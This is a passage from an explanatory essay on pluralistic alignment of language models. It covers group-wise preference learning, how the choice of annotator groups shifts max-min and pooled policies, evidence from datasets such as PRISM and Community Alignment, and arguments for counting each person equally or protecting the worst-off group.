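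Reproducing a population's opinions is a different aim from giving each person a reply they like. If the model draws a belief at random in proportion to these shares, at most 45 percent of people get a reply that matches their own belief. A model that always gave the majority belief would match 56 percent. Someone studying public opinion would want the model that reproduces the shares, while a user asking for advice might be better served by one that knew more about them.

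### When people belong to several groups

The five countries do not overlap, but most other groupings of people do. For example, a woman of 50 who works from home belongs to at least three groups. Treating every combination of memberships as a separate group can turn $K$ groups into as many as $2^K$, most with very few comparisons. In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues proposed Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, which learns one group-conditioned policy for overlapping groups from a single comparison per user.

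It applies the aim of Nash learning from human feedback, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, to each named group. Take any rival that gives everyone the same distribution of responses within the KL limit. Its margin over the learned policy is its chance of winning a comparison minus its chance of losing. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average margin of the strongest such rival among the members of group $k$ is at most

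$$\varepsilon_k=8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{Tp_k}}+\frac{8RH}{Tp_k},$$

simultaneously for every group. $T$ is the number of comparisons, $p_k$ is the share of the population in group $k$, and $H$ grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. With $m$ responses to choose from, $R$ is $m-1$ if the algorithm draws one response in each pair from its current policy, and $m(m-1)/2$ if it picks pairs at random.

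As $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks, the bound on each group's distortion approaches $D(\kappa)$, the best possible value for a whole population. Each group's distortion is measured against the best fixed distribution for that group, which is a higher standard than the best distribution for everyone. If all members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the bound approaches 1. Well-chosen groups improve the guarantee, but it stays at $D(\kappa)$ if group membership is unrelated to preferences.

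The guarantee requires a lot of data. Brodkey and colleagues' coffee study, described below, had four options, six groups and about 3,000 training comparisons, and its smallest group contained 14 percent of people. With $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives $\varepsilon_k\approx2.5$ for that group, although a margin can never exceed 1. Reducing $\varepsilon_k$ to 0.1 would take about 1.35 million comparisons, all on one question. The experiments therefore had to test whether the method works with realistic amounts of data.

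A guarantee that holds for each group may not hold for the population if the groups overlap. Suppose everyone values response A at 1 and B at 0, and there are three equally common types of user. One group contains the first and second types, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives A only to the second type achieves half of the maximum value in each group but only a third in the population, because both groups count the same satisfied users. Brodkey and colleagues address this by adding a group that contains everyone.

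### How one comparison updates every group

For each group, the algorithm keeps a weight and a separate distribution of responses, which Brodkey and colleagues call a specialist. A user gets a weighted average of the specialists for the groups they belong to.

Suppose a man over 45 belongs to two groups, "everyone" and "over 45", and will be served one of several coffees. The specialist for everyone picks coffee A 35 percent of the time and coffee D 5 percent. The specialist for the over-45s picks A 10 percent of the time and D 30 percent. If the two specialists are weighted 0.8 and 0.2, he gets A 30 percent of the time and D 10 percent.

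He now compares A with D and chooses D. When the algorithm draws one option from its current policy, the winner's score is the loser's share of the pair's combined probability, so D scores $0.3/0.4=0.75$. The loser's score is minus the winner's share, so A scores $-0.1/0.4=-0.25$. Averaged over the policy he was getting, the score is $0.1\times0.75-0.3\times0.25=0$. A win for an option that the policy seldom gives scores higher than a win for one it gives often.

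The over-45 specialist has an average score of $0.3\times0.75-0.1\times0.25=0.2$, and the specialist for everyone has $-0.05$. At the starting learning rate of 0.5, the algorithm multiplies the first weight by $1+0.5\times0.2=1.1$ and the second by 0.975. The weights become 0.22 and 0.78, so over-45s now get slightly more of what their own specialist recommends. Both specialists also raise their probability of D and lower their probability of A, and the algorithm pulls back any specialist that has gone past the KL limit.

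His one comparison therefore counts towards both groups, while groups he does not belong to do not change. The learning rates fall as a group accumulates evidence. The final policy is the average of the policies from every step.

This procedure chooses from a short list of responses to one prompt. Unlike group-robust preference optimization, it does not yet train a language model. A language model can produce so many responses that $R$ would be enormous.

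### Coffee and the colour of the sky

Brodkey and colleagues measured how much utility a policy delivers using ratings from a public tasting, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They set aside a tenth of the respondents to help choose the groups, which left 3,369. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with children, people who work from home, and people who rated their own coffee expertise at 4 or lower.

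In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Four were correct but differed in style and technical detail, and two were wrong. In both studies, each training respondent supplied one comparison, which the option with the higher rating always won. The results were measured on held-out ratings. The table gives the average distortion of the worst group, where lower is better.

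| Policy | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise Learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Groupwise Learning with "everyone" as the only group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Untrained, every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means the group gets 78 percent of the utility that its best fixed distribution would give it, and 1.08 means 93 percent. The third row uses the same algorithm without the groups, so almost all of the improvement comes from answering groups differently. Choosing informative pairs helped only a little, as Groupwise Learning still achieved 1.09 for coffee and 1.10 for the answers with random pairs. Its advantage over the two trained single policies also remained when comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry model at various noise levels.

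For the worst coffee group, both trained single policies did worse than no training. They raised average utility but lowered it for several groups, because they moved everyone towards coffees that were preferred overall but not by some groups. A looser KL limit made this worse by letting Nash learning move further towards those coffees. Under Groupwise Learning, loosening the limit improved the worst group's result, from 1.11 at the tightest limit to 1.07 at the loosest. An untrained policy was a poor choice for the question about the sky, where it gave one of the two wrong answers a third of the time.

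These comparisons favour the method in some ways. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups after looking at the coffee data, and deliberately included three whose preferences ran against the population's in the reserved sample: older people, women and people with less expertise. Conditioning on the group can help such people most. The studies also don't compare Groupwise Learning with any other method that uses group membership, so they cannot show whether it beats group-robust preference optimization or Nash learning applied to each combination of groups.

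Even with ratings, the results depend on where the zero point is set. Brodkey and colleagues set the lowest rating to a utility of 0 and the highest to 1. If a group gets 0.50 on that scale and could have had 0.64, its distortion is 1.28. If the worst coffee were worth 0.5 to a drinker instead of nothing, both utilities would rise by 0.5 and the distortion would be $1.14/1.00 = 1.14$.

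## How the choice of groups changes the result

Under a group-wise objective, two developers with the same comparisons and the same welfare rule can train opposite policies if one groups annotators by country and the other by age. Brodkey and colleagues chose their groups of coffee tasters partly because three of the groups disagreed with the rest of the tasters, and a different choice of groups would have produced a different policy. A pooled reward model does not depend on how the developer divides the annotators.

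### The same votes under several partitions

Suppose annotators come from two countries and two age bands, with equal numbers in each of the four cells. In both countries, 90 percent of the young and 30 percent of the old prefer response A to response B. Overall, 60 percent prefer A, so the pooled reward for A is 0.41 higher than for B.

If a developer groups by country, each group has the same 60–40 split as the whole. Both group rewards favour A by 0.41, and every objective selects A. If the developer groups by age, the young favour A by $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx2.20$ and the old favour B by $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. With each group's zero at its less-liked response, the max-min policy gives A with probability $q$, where

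$$2.20\,q=0.85\,(1-q),\qquad q\approx0.28.$$

Response A, which 60 percent of people in each country prefer, appears only 28 percent of the time when the groups are the two age bands. The KL penalty does little to narrow the difference between the two groupings. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives both responses equally often, the policy gives A 98 percent of the time when the groups are the two countries and still 28 percent when they are the two age bands.

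The table adds some finer partitions of the same people.

| Groups | Share of each group preferring A | A's lead, pooled | A's lead, equal-weight average | How often max-min gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries | 60%, 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 | Always |
| Two age bands | 90%, 30% | 0.41 | 0.67 | 28% |
| Country and age together | 90%, 90%, 30%, 30% | 0.41 | 0.67 | 28% |
| The young, and the old in three equal bands | 90%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 0.41 | −0.09 | 28% |
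| The young, and the old in two halves that differ | 90%, 45%, 15% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 8% |

Splitting the older annotators into three identical age bands changes the winner under an equal-weight average, because it raises their total weight from a half to three quarters. Weighting each band by its share of annotators prevents this and brings A's lead back to 0.67. The split doesn't change the minimum, because three copies of a group have the same lowest reward as one.

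The minimum changes instead when a split separates people who disagree. In the last row, one half of the old is almost evenly divided and has a reward gap of only 0.20. No policy can benefit this half much, so it usually has the lowest reward, and the max-min objective gives it B almost all the time.

With fitted group rewards, splitting a group can raise the minimum. A group divided 50–50 between A and B has no reward gap, so with these zero points it scores zero under every policy, and the max-min objective has the same value for all of them. If the developer splits that group into halves that prefer A by 90–10 and B by 90–10, an even mix of A and B is worth about 1.1 to each half. The minimum could not rise this way if a group's reward were the average of its members' rewards, because at least one part would be at or below that average.

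Max-min is most sensitive to the choice of groups when a group is split almost evenly. Suppose 60 percent of a population prefers A, and the population is divided into two equal groups. If 51 percent of one group and 69 percent of the other prefer A, max-min always gives A. If the figures are 49 and 71 percent, it gives A only 4 percent of the time. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the drop is only from 60 to 40 percent, mostly because the penalty keeps both policies close to the reference model. With 100 comparisons from a group, the standard error on a share near one half is 5 percentage points, so chance alone could decide which result a developer gets.

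### When every annotator is a group

If the objective is an average, a developer can in principle avoid choosing a partition by making each annotator a group. As groups shrink, the share-weighted average of group rewards approaches the average of individual rewards, which does not depend on how annotators are grouped.

For max-min the limit also exists, but a few people determine it. Let $a$ be the smallest margin by which any supporter of A prefers it, and $b$ the smallest margin by which any supporter of B prefers it. If each person's scale has its zero at the response they like less, the policy gives A with probability $b/(a+b)$. When all preferences are equally strong, this probability is one half, whether B has 40 supporters in a hundred or one in a million. When $a=0.01$ and $b=0.001$, the policy gives A 9 percent of the time, and two people with very weak preferences have determined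 the result for everyone. If the zero is instead at each person's favourite, the person with the strongest preference on each side determines the result.

Annotators also supply too few comparisons to fit a separate reward to each person. The median annotator supplied 19 comparisons in the PRISM dataset and 67 in Community Alignment, spread over many prompts. Any practical method therefore has to use data from other annotators, which requires some assumption about which annotators resemble each other.

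### How much the choice of raters matters in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first large set of feedback that links each judgement to a detailed profile of the person who made it. Between 22 November and 22 December 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics but were told to include some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects. In the opening turn, up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

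The sample includes groups from the United Kingdom and the United States matched to census data on age, sex and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate country studies so that countries with many crowdworkers would not dominate. Everyone took part in English, and the sample remains disproportionately white, Western and educated.

In one analysis, Kirk and colleagues tested whether different people prefer different models. When they ranked the models by wins within each region, some landed far from their overall positions. Palm-2 fell four places among participants in the United States, Llama-7b fell seven in Asia, and Mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. Some of this is probably noise, since the top ten models had fairly similar chances of ranking first when the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random. Topic also mattered. Zephyr-7b did well in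 conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in unguided ones.

Comparing groups is complicated because they ask about different topics. For example, older participants talked more about elections and travel, and people outside the United States asked less about abortion. A group's reward may differ because its members value different things in a reply or because they asked for different things. Participants still disagreed when the topic was the same. In one cluster of prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists, and their preferences differed.

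Another analysis in the same paper is close to a direct test of group-wise selection. Kirk and colleagues drew a panel of raters, let the panel pick the model with the highest mean rating, and then measured how well that model suited various populations. Four kinds of panel had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from a representative sample. The other three kinds each had 100 people, who were all male, all white, or all aged 45 or over.

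Smaller panels more often picked a model with lower average welfare. Panels drawn from one group tended to serve people outside it worse. In the American data, a panel of 100 men produced worse results for the population than a representative panel of 100 people. But a panel of 100 white raters appeared to produce slightly better results for the population as a whole than the representative panel, while leaving non-white people worse off. An average over the whole population would therefore rank the white and representative panels differently than a minimum over ethnic groups would.

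No model came close to suiting everyone. The model Americans chose most often won 45 percent of the time against three others, compared with 25 percent by chance. Kirk and colleagues take this as a reason not to expect one model to satisfy a whole population. I would put less weight on the figure, because the models' answers vary from prompt to prompt, and even identical raters would not pick the same model every time.

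### Five countries that look alike on some questions

Meta created Community Alignment to try to fill several of these gaps. Its annotators chose among four replies, three written to express diverse values and one ordinary reply from Llama. About 66 percent of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and a subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each of the five countries. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44 percent of the comparisons, which could help a developer tell a disagreement about values from one about length or tone.

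The earlier survey found wide variation within every country and also provides the clearest test of whether country is a useful grouping. Zhang and colleagues showed each person 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, with four replies to each to choose from. They also scored each person on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression.

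Those two scales come from the World Values Survey, where they separate countries well. They did not separate the five countries on the chatbot replies, where the distributions were similar and each centred on balanced replies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were everyday ones, whereas the survey asks about God, abortion and national pride.

The countries did differ in how often people chose the ordinary Llama reply. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out of their main analysis because the reply usually leaned secular or towards self-expression and would have skewed the scores. Americans chose it 61 percent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. Despite this 26-point range, differences between the countries account for only about 3 percent of the variance if we count each choice as 1 for the Llama reply and 0 for any other.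 The other 97 percent lies within countries and includes differences between people, between prompts and between one person's choices.

Country matters more for other questions. Using World Values Survey answers from 59 countries, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) found in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* that country separated people better than the other groupings they considered, including gender, age, education and income. A developer might reasonably group users by country if they mostly ask about religion and family, but would gain little from doing so if they want wedding toasts.

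### Reward models for seven countries

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (June 2026) used PRISM to test whether separate country rewards improve predictions. They trained a reward model for each of Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Each started from a general reward model, either a small one from the OpenAssistant project or the larger Tülu 3, which has eight billion parameters.

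Their method changes which of a country's comparisons count. A filter removes most pairs on which the general model already agrees with the country's annotators. The remaining pairs get the weight

$$W=\min\big(e^{(r_{\text{gen}}(y_w)-r_{\text{gen}}(y_l))/\beta},\,1\big),$$

where $r_{\text{gen}}$ is the general model's reward and $\beta$ here controls how sharply the weight falls. With $\beta=1$, if the general model scores the rejected reply 2 units above the chosen one, the pair counts for only 0.14. The method therefore learns mostly from mild disagreements, and treats a strong one as more likely to be an error or an extreme opinion.

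The table gives average accuracy over the seven countries, in percent. The last column covers only test pairs on which the country's annotators and the general OpenAssistant model disagree, so this model scores zero there by definition.

| Training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 | OpenAssistant, disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, no country data | 58.6 | 62.6 | 0 |
| All of the country's comparisons | 62.1 | 62.9 | 27.4 |
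| Filter only | 46.9 | 39.1 | 63.0 |
| Weights only | 61.1 | 63.0 | 18.2 |
| Filter and weights | 62.7 | 61.4 | 40.6 |
| Filter and weights, tuned settings | 63.4 | 61.8 | 28.7 |

Ordinary training on a country's data raised the small model's accuracy by 3.6 points and the large model's by 0.3. The columns imply that training corrected the small model's answers on about 11 of every 100 test pairs and introduced errors on about 8. With the filter alone, the large model did much worse than guessing because it learned to contradict the general view even where the country shared it.

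The reported gain of up to 7 points over ordinary training comes from Mexico, where the small model reached 67.7 percent with untuned settings and 63.4 percent with tuned ones. Oh and colleagues included countries with more than 20 participants and kept 15 percent of participants for testing. A country with 40 participants would have six in its test set, so differences of a few points between methods could easily be due to which six people were in it.

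More seriously, Oh and colleagues compare each country's model with a general model that was not trained on PRISM, rather than with one trained on PRISM participants from all the countries together. The gain could therefore come from training on PRISM's kind of conversation and have little to do with Chile or Canada. Testing against a pooled model trained on the same number of comparisons from other countries would settle this.

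They also compared rewards with survey answers from GlobalOpinionQA. Similarity to the country's answers rose from 83.0 to 89.7 percent on average over four countries, although Australia's figure fell slightly. But they chose those four because the method had already done best there on PRISM. All the training data were in English, so the results for Chile, Mexico and Israel describe people willing to talk to a chatbot in a language that most of their compatriots do not use at home.

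*PLURAL* (2026), a dataset paper published a month later, argues that PRISM is too small and too Western to train country-specific models. Community Alignment has more data. After keeping only the prompts that annotators wrote themselves, *PLURAL* had 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil.

### Age, income and other traits

The best real counterpart to the country and age example comes from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compares 28 models using the preferences of 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom, who talked to two anonymous models at once and said which they preferred. The study groups participants by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country.

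Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led overall and in the older groups of both countries. Someone choosing one model for all Americans would therefore have picked Gemini over the model that young Americans ranked first.

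A change in rank can exaggerate a change in preference. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small shift in opinion could move one of them several places. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that demographic samples matter. Still, the same age pattern appears in both countries, which is hard to attribute to chance.

These comparisons are between finished models, but Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined whose opinions seven openly available reward models scored most highly. Elle had each model score every answer option for 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared the resulting distribution of answers with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

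How closely a reward model matched people in general depended mainly on the model. On PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The ranking of groups was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.67 across the seven models on the survey questions. The correlation was higher for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but lower for ethnicity (0.30) and citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and this pattern remained when a model was told which group to represent.

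I am not sure how much of this reflects opinions. A reward model with small gaps between its scores gives every answer nearly the same probability, so it will look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. All seven models could have small gaps without favoring the same political views. Still, the study shows that a reward model with no record of groups can fit some of them consistently better than others.

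### Weighting demographic groups

After choosing demographic groups, a developer must still decide how much weight to give each one. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) compared three sets of weights for predicting survey answers, not for training a reward. For each question and country, a language model wrote several points of view for each demographic group, and another model estimated how a person with each view would answer. The method averaged these answers within each group, then combined the groups using population weights, equal weights or inverse weights that favour small groups.

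The figures below are distances from the real national answers over 28,763 combinations of country and question, so lower is better.

| Model | Population weights | Equal weights | Inverse weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 |

Equal weights did best every time, even though the target was the opinion of the whole population, which population weights should reproduce. Wu and colleagues found that the predictions were worse for groups with larger weights, so population weighting gave the most influence to the worst predictions. The population weights were also approximate. National statistics rarely count groups as specific as young Catholic women with a degree, so Wu and colleagues multiplied the share of people with each trait as if the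 traits were independent.

Equal and inverse weights gave almost the same results because the two sets of weights are nearly identical. The inverse weight of group $i$ is proportional to $1-w_i$, where $w_i$ is its population share. With 50 groups, equal weighting gives each group 2 percent, while inverse weighting gives 1.8 percent to a group with 10 percent of the population and 2.0 percent to a group with 0.1 percent. The experiment is therefore a weak test of strongly favouring small groups. Results for all three sets of weights differ by less than 0.01, while the method improved on the main alternative by 0.03 to 0.09.

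### Disagreement between groups and within them

All of these groupings leave people in the same group disagreeing with one another. For a comparison of two responses, the total variance in choices divides exactly into a part between groups and a part within them:

$$p(1-p)=\sum_u\eta(u)\,(p_u-p)^2+\sum_u\eta(u)\,p_u(1-p_u).$$

In the example with two countries and two age bands, the total disagreement is 0.24. Country accounts for none of it and age for 0.09, or 37.5 percent. Most of the disagreement is therefore within age bands, even though the old and the young prefer different responses by wide margins.

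Demographic traits explain little of the disagreement about whether a text is offensive. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) measured this on three datasets in which many people judged the same texts. No single trait explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation in judgements of a text, and in two of the datasets the highest figures were 2.6 and 1.7 percent. People overall agreed between 63 and 71 percent of the time, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

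Two groups can have opposite majorities even when the trait that divides them explains little of the variance in preferences. If a trait divides people into two equal groups and explains 6.2 percent of the variance on an evenly split question, about 62 percent of one group prefer response A and about 38 percent of the other do. A max-min objective would treat these as opposed groups and alternate between the two responses. But a developer who used the trait to guess one person's preference would be wrong about 38 percent of the time.

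Wang and colleagues tested this difference between groups and individuals by asking language models to predict judgements with and without a description of the annotator's traits. They checked the predictions for individuals, for groups and for the whole population. For nine models prompted without further training, accuracy on individuals stayed at about 59 percent when the traits were added. When the models also reasoned about how the traits might matter, the squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.235 for groups and from 0.191 to 0.128 for the population. For four models with further training, individual accuracy dropped from 58.3 to 56.5 percent, while the population error fell from 0.120 to 0.075.

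They attribute this to personal quirks cancelling when many judgements are averaged. If quirks have variance $\sigma^2$, they add $\sigma^2/n$ to the squared error in predicting the average of $n$ people. Suppose $\sigma^2=0.2$ and knowing people's traits cuts the rest of the error from 0.05 to 0.03. For one person, the total error falls from 0.25 to 0.23, which would be hard to notice. For the average of 20 people, it falls from 0.06 to 0.04.

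Part of the gain may come simply from varying the prompt. Without annotator traits, the model receives the same prompt for every annotator, so it tends to give the same yes or no each time, and its average answer is close to 0 or 1. Adding traits varies the prompt and moves the average towards the middle, where most real averages lie. This would reduce the squared error even if the model had learned nothing true about any group. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that traits improved the estimate of how people *in general* would react, which should not depend on the person described.

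Traits can help a group reward estimate what the group's members choose on average. They helped least with choosing a reply for one person, which is what a group-conditioned policy uses the group to do.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues gave the same warning three years earlier in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), named for the mistake of inferring something about a person from the average of their group. They added layers for each demographic group to models that predicted how individual annotators would label toxic text, but this did not significantly improve the models.

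When language models play human annotators, the group they are assigned determines their answers far more strongly than it does among people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared real survey answers with simulated ones. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60 to 69 percent among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5 percent among real Americans and as much as 67 percent among simulated ones. This is a reason to discount the larger gains that group-wise methods achieved with simulated annotators, such as those in Chakraborty and colleagues' test with GPT-4.

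### Declared groups and learned clusters

If traits explain so little, a developer can instead group annotators by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does when it assigns each annotator to the reward model that fits them best. The most informative comparison of the two approaches is *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025). In that study, a language model read some of a person's past ratings and wrote a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings.

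A person's past ratings reduced the prediction error most, followed by the written descriptions of the person and then demographic traits. The descriptions preserved more than 70 percent of the useful information in the ratings. Traits gave only a small and usually insignificant improvement, except on a survey of American political opinion, where party affiliation was a strong predictor.

To form clusters, they took 100 of the written descriptions, chose the few that together best predicted everyone's ratings, and assigned each person to the closest one. Two clusters kept 60 percent of the useful information in judgements about the safety of chatbot conversations, and 51 percent in the political survey. Eight clusters did about as well on both as a separate description for each person. On hate speech and moral judgements, the clusters kept much less, though at least 20 percent. On the large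 datasets that recorded traits, the clusters predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because assigning a person to a cluster requires their earlier answers to similar questions, while assigning them to a demographic group requires only a form. A new user who has rated nothing can't be placed in a cluster, so demographic traits may be all a developer has. PRISM, the study's only dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, was one of two datasets that were too small for firm conclusions. The evidence from reward models is weaker still, since Shashidhar and colleagues' clusters of real annotators improved accuracy by only about one point.

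Groups that better predict people's choices also disagree more sharply. An algorithm that sorts people by their choices separates them into groups whose choices differ as much as possible. In the example with two countries and two age bands, it could find the 60 percent who chose A and the 40 percent who chose B, if each person's choices were consistent. Both groups would then be nearly unanimous, and if their preferences were equally strong, a max-min policy would give each response half the time. With people grouped by country, it would always give A. A developer who picked the more accurate partition would therefore move the policy further from the majority's choice without having decided that the minority deserved more protection.

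Clusters can also change when the data change. People who were grouped by religion under the old prompts might be grouped by how much detail they like after a batch of cooking prompts is added. The group whose reward was lowest before may no longer exist. National and age groups stay the same when the data change, and their members know that they belong to them.

### What comparisons alone cannot reveal

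Learned clusters require data from which clusters can be learned, and anonymous pairwise comparisons are not enough however many there are. Consider three populations that choose among responses A, B and C without noise:

| Population | How A–B, B–C and A–C each split | How often B comes first | A response that nobody ranks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rank A, B, C; half rank C, B, A | 50–50 | Never | B |
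| Half rank B, A, C; half rank C, A, B | 50–50 | Half the time | A |
| All six rankings equally common | 50–50 | A third of the time | None |

Every pair of responses splits evenly in all three populations, so the comparisons are identical. No clustering algorithm could determine which population supplied the data, even though B is the obvious compromise for one population and A for another. If each annotator ranks all three responses, how often B comes first distinguishes these two populations.

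In 2025 Chidambaram and colleagues proved that rankings of three or more responses can identify hidden annotator types, but pairwise comparisons cannot. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites their work as a reason to collect richer feedback, since yes-or-no labels can mix the preferences of several subpopulations in ways that no later analysis can separate. The result assumes unlimited data, so a developer cannot use it to work out how many rankings would be enough.

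Shirali and colleagues prove that when preference pairs do not record who made each choice, no estimator in a broad class that includes ordinary loss minimisation can reliably recover even how much a reward gap varies across users. A developer with only such data could not check whether the population was divided before deciding whether to use a group-wise objective.

Linking each person's answers recovers some of this. It can distinguish sixty convinced secularists and forty convinced believers from a hundred waverers with the same totals. If each person answers twice, the convinced always give the same answer, while a waverer who picks the secular reply 60 percent of the time gives the same answer twice only 52 percent of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$). But with $n$ repeated answers per person to one question, the data determine only the first $n$ moments of the distribution of choice probabilities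 (its mean, its spread and so on), so populations that share those moments look the same no matter how many people take part.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies the effects of repeating questions and of letting annotators decline to choose. Without the option to decline, an annotator who finds two replies equally good, or cannot compare them, has to pick one and appears to have a preference. The paper proves that either change distinguishes some populations that look identical under plain comparisons, and that both together distinguish more than either alone. It also points out that a better estimator cannot make up for the information missing from plain comparisons.

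Some existing datasets contain more than pairwise comparisons. PRISM's participants rated up to four opening replies, which ranks them all, and Community Alignment's annotators picked the best of four. Pooled training allows a developer to split these records into separate anonymous pairs, but doing so discards the links between pairs that would show which people disagree.

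## Arguments for equal weight per person and for protecting the worst-off group

Developers would face a moral question even if they knew exactly what each person prefers, because any single policy disappoints someone on a contested prompt. Numbering the premises of the arguments for equal weight and for protecting the worst-off group makes it easier to see where each argument can fail.

### The case for pooling

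1. Each person's judgement should count equally.
2. Pooling comparisons counts each person's judgement equally.
3. So developers should pool comparisons.

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which *The Sign Estimator* restates for language models, is the best support for premise 1. It assumes that both users' and society's preferences about uncertain outcomes follow expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. It also assumes that society treats users symmetrically and is indifferent between two options whenever every user is. The only measure of social welfare that meets these conditions is the sum of everyone's utilities.

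Anyone who prefers max-min has to reject the assumption that society's preferences should follow expected utility. Suppose reply A is worth 1 to one person and 0 to another, and reply C is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. A society that treats the two people symmetrically is indifferent between A and C, so under expected utility it must also be indifferent between A and a coin flip that picks A or C. The max-min objective ranks the coin flip higher because it gives each person an expected value of 0.5.

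However, the theorem gives equal weight to people's utilities, whereas premise 1 is about their judgements. In the college chatbot example, the grant information was worth 10 to a student who needed it and −1 to anyone else. Summing utilities gives that student's preference ten times the weight of another student's, while counting judgements gives each student one vote. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on AI alignment, draws a similar conclusion from the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Both arguments support averaging welfare, which pooled comparisons measure poorly.

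Premise 2 is false as it stands, because pooling gives equal weight to each comparison, not to each person. Reweighting can correct that, but it cannot add the preferences of people who never annotate, such as the 30 percent of a chatbot's users who might live in countries where the developer hired no annotators. As Rawat points out, a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors does not optimise society's preferences.

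Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if fairness required nothing beyond equal influence. Suppose 100 people split 60–40 on each of 100 prompts, and the policy always follows the majority. If the same 40 people are in the minority every time, they never get the reply they prefer. If the minority is a new random 40 people each time, almost everyone gets the reply they prefer on between 50 and 70 prompts. The average is 60 prompts per person in both cases.

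Majority rule is easier to defend in the second case. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that people often think a vote gives the losers a reason to comply, particularly when they could win on other issues, though some philosophers are sceptical. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes a stricter standard, proportionality, under which a group that makes up x percent of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least x percent of the decisions. Under this standard, the permanent minority in the example would get its way on about 40 prompts.

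Pooling has a defence that a simple majority vote lacks. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over those with narrower but stronger support. A permanent minority may therefore get an acceptable compromise, if the candidate responses include one. The usual objection to the Borda count is that it rewards bland responses.

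Gopinadh and colleagues call pooling procedurally unfair because it gives more influence to preferences that appear more often in the data. But if every person supplies the same number of comparisons, a larger group has more influence because each member counts equally. Their objection therefore has to start from the premise that groups have claims of their own, rather than from equal weight per person.

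### What annotators' judgements are for

Whether averaging is reasonable depends on the role annotators play when they choose a reply. Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may give *evidence* about a fact, including what a community believes. Or they may have *authority* to decide how the system behaves, as representatives of the wider population.

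OpenAI's work on InstructGPT fits the first role. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened applicants partly by how well their labels agreed with the researchers' labels. If the aim is to reproduce the designers' view, an annotator who disagrees with it has made a mistake. Pooling is then a sensible way to average out such mistakes, while a max-min objective would protect the group that had misunderstood the instructions most.

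Averaging also makes sense when annotators estimate an independent fact, such as whether a stated medication dose is correct. If each annotator is right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of 11 is right 75 percent of the time and a majority vote of 101 about 98 percent, an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. Equal weight is best only if annotators are equally reliable. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time should get a weight of $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx2.20$, more than five times the $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ for someone who is right 60 percent of the time. The worst-off group gets no priority in this case, because a group that is wrong about the dose has no claim to a wrong answer.

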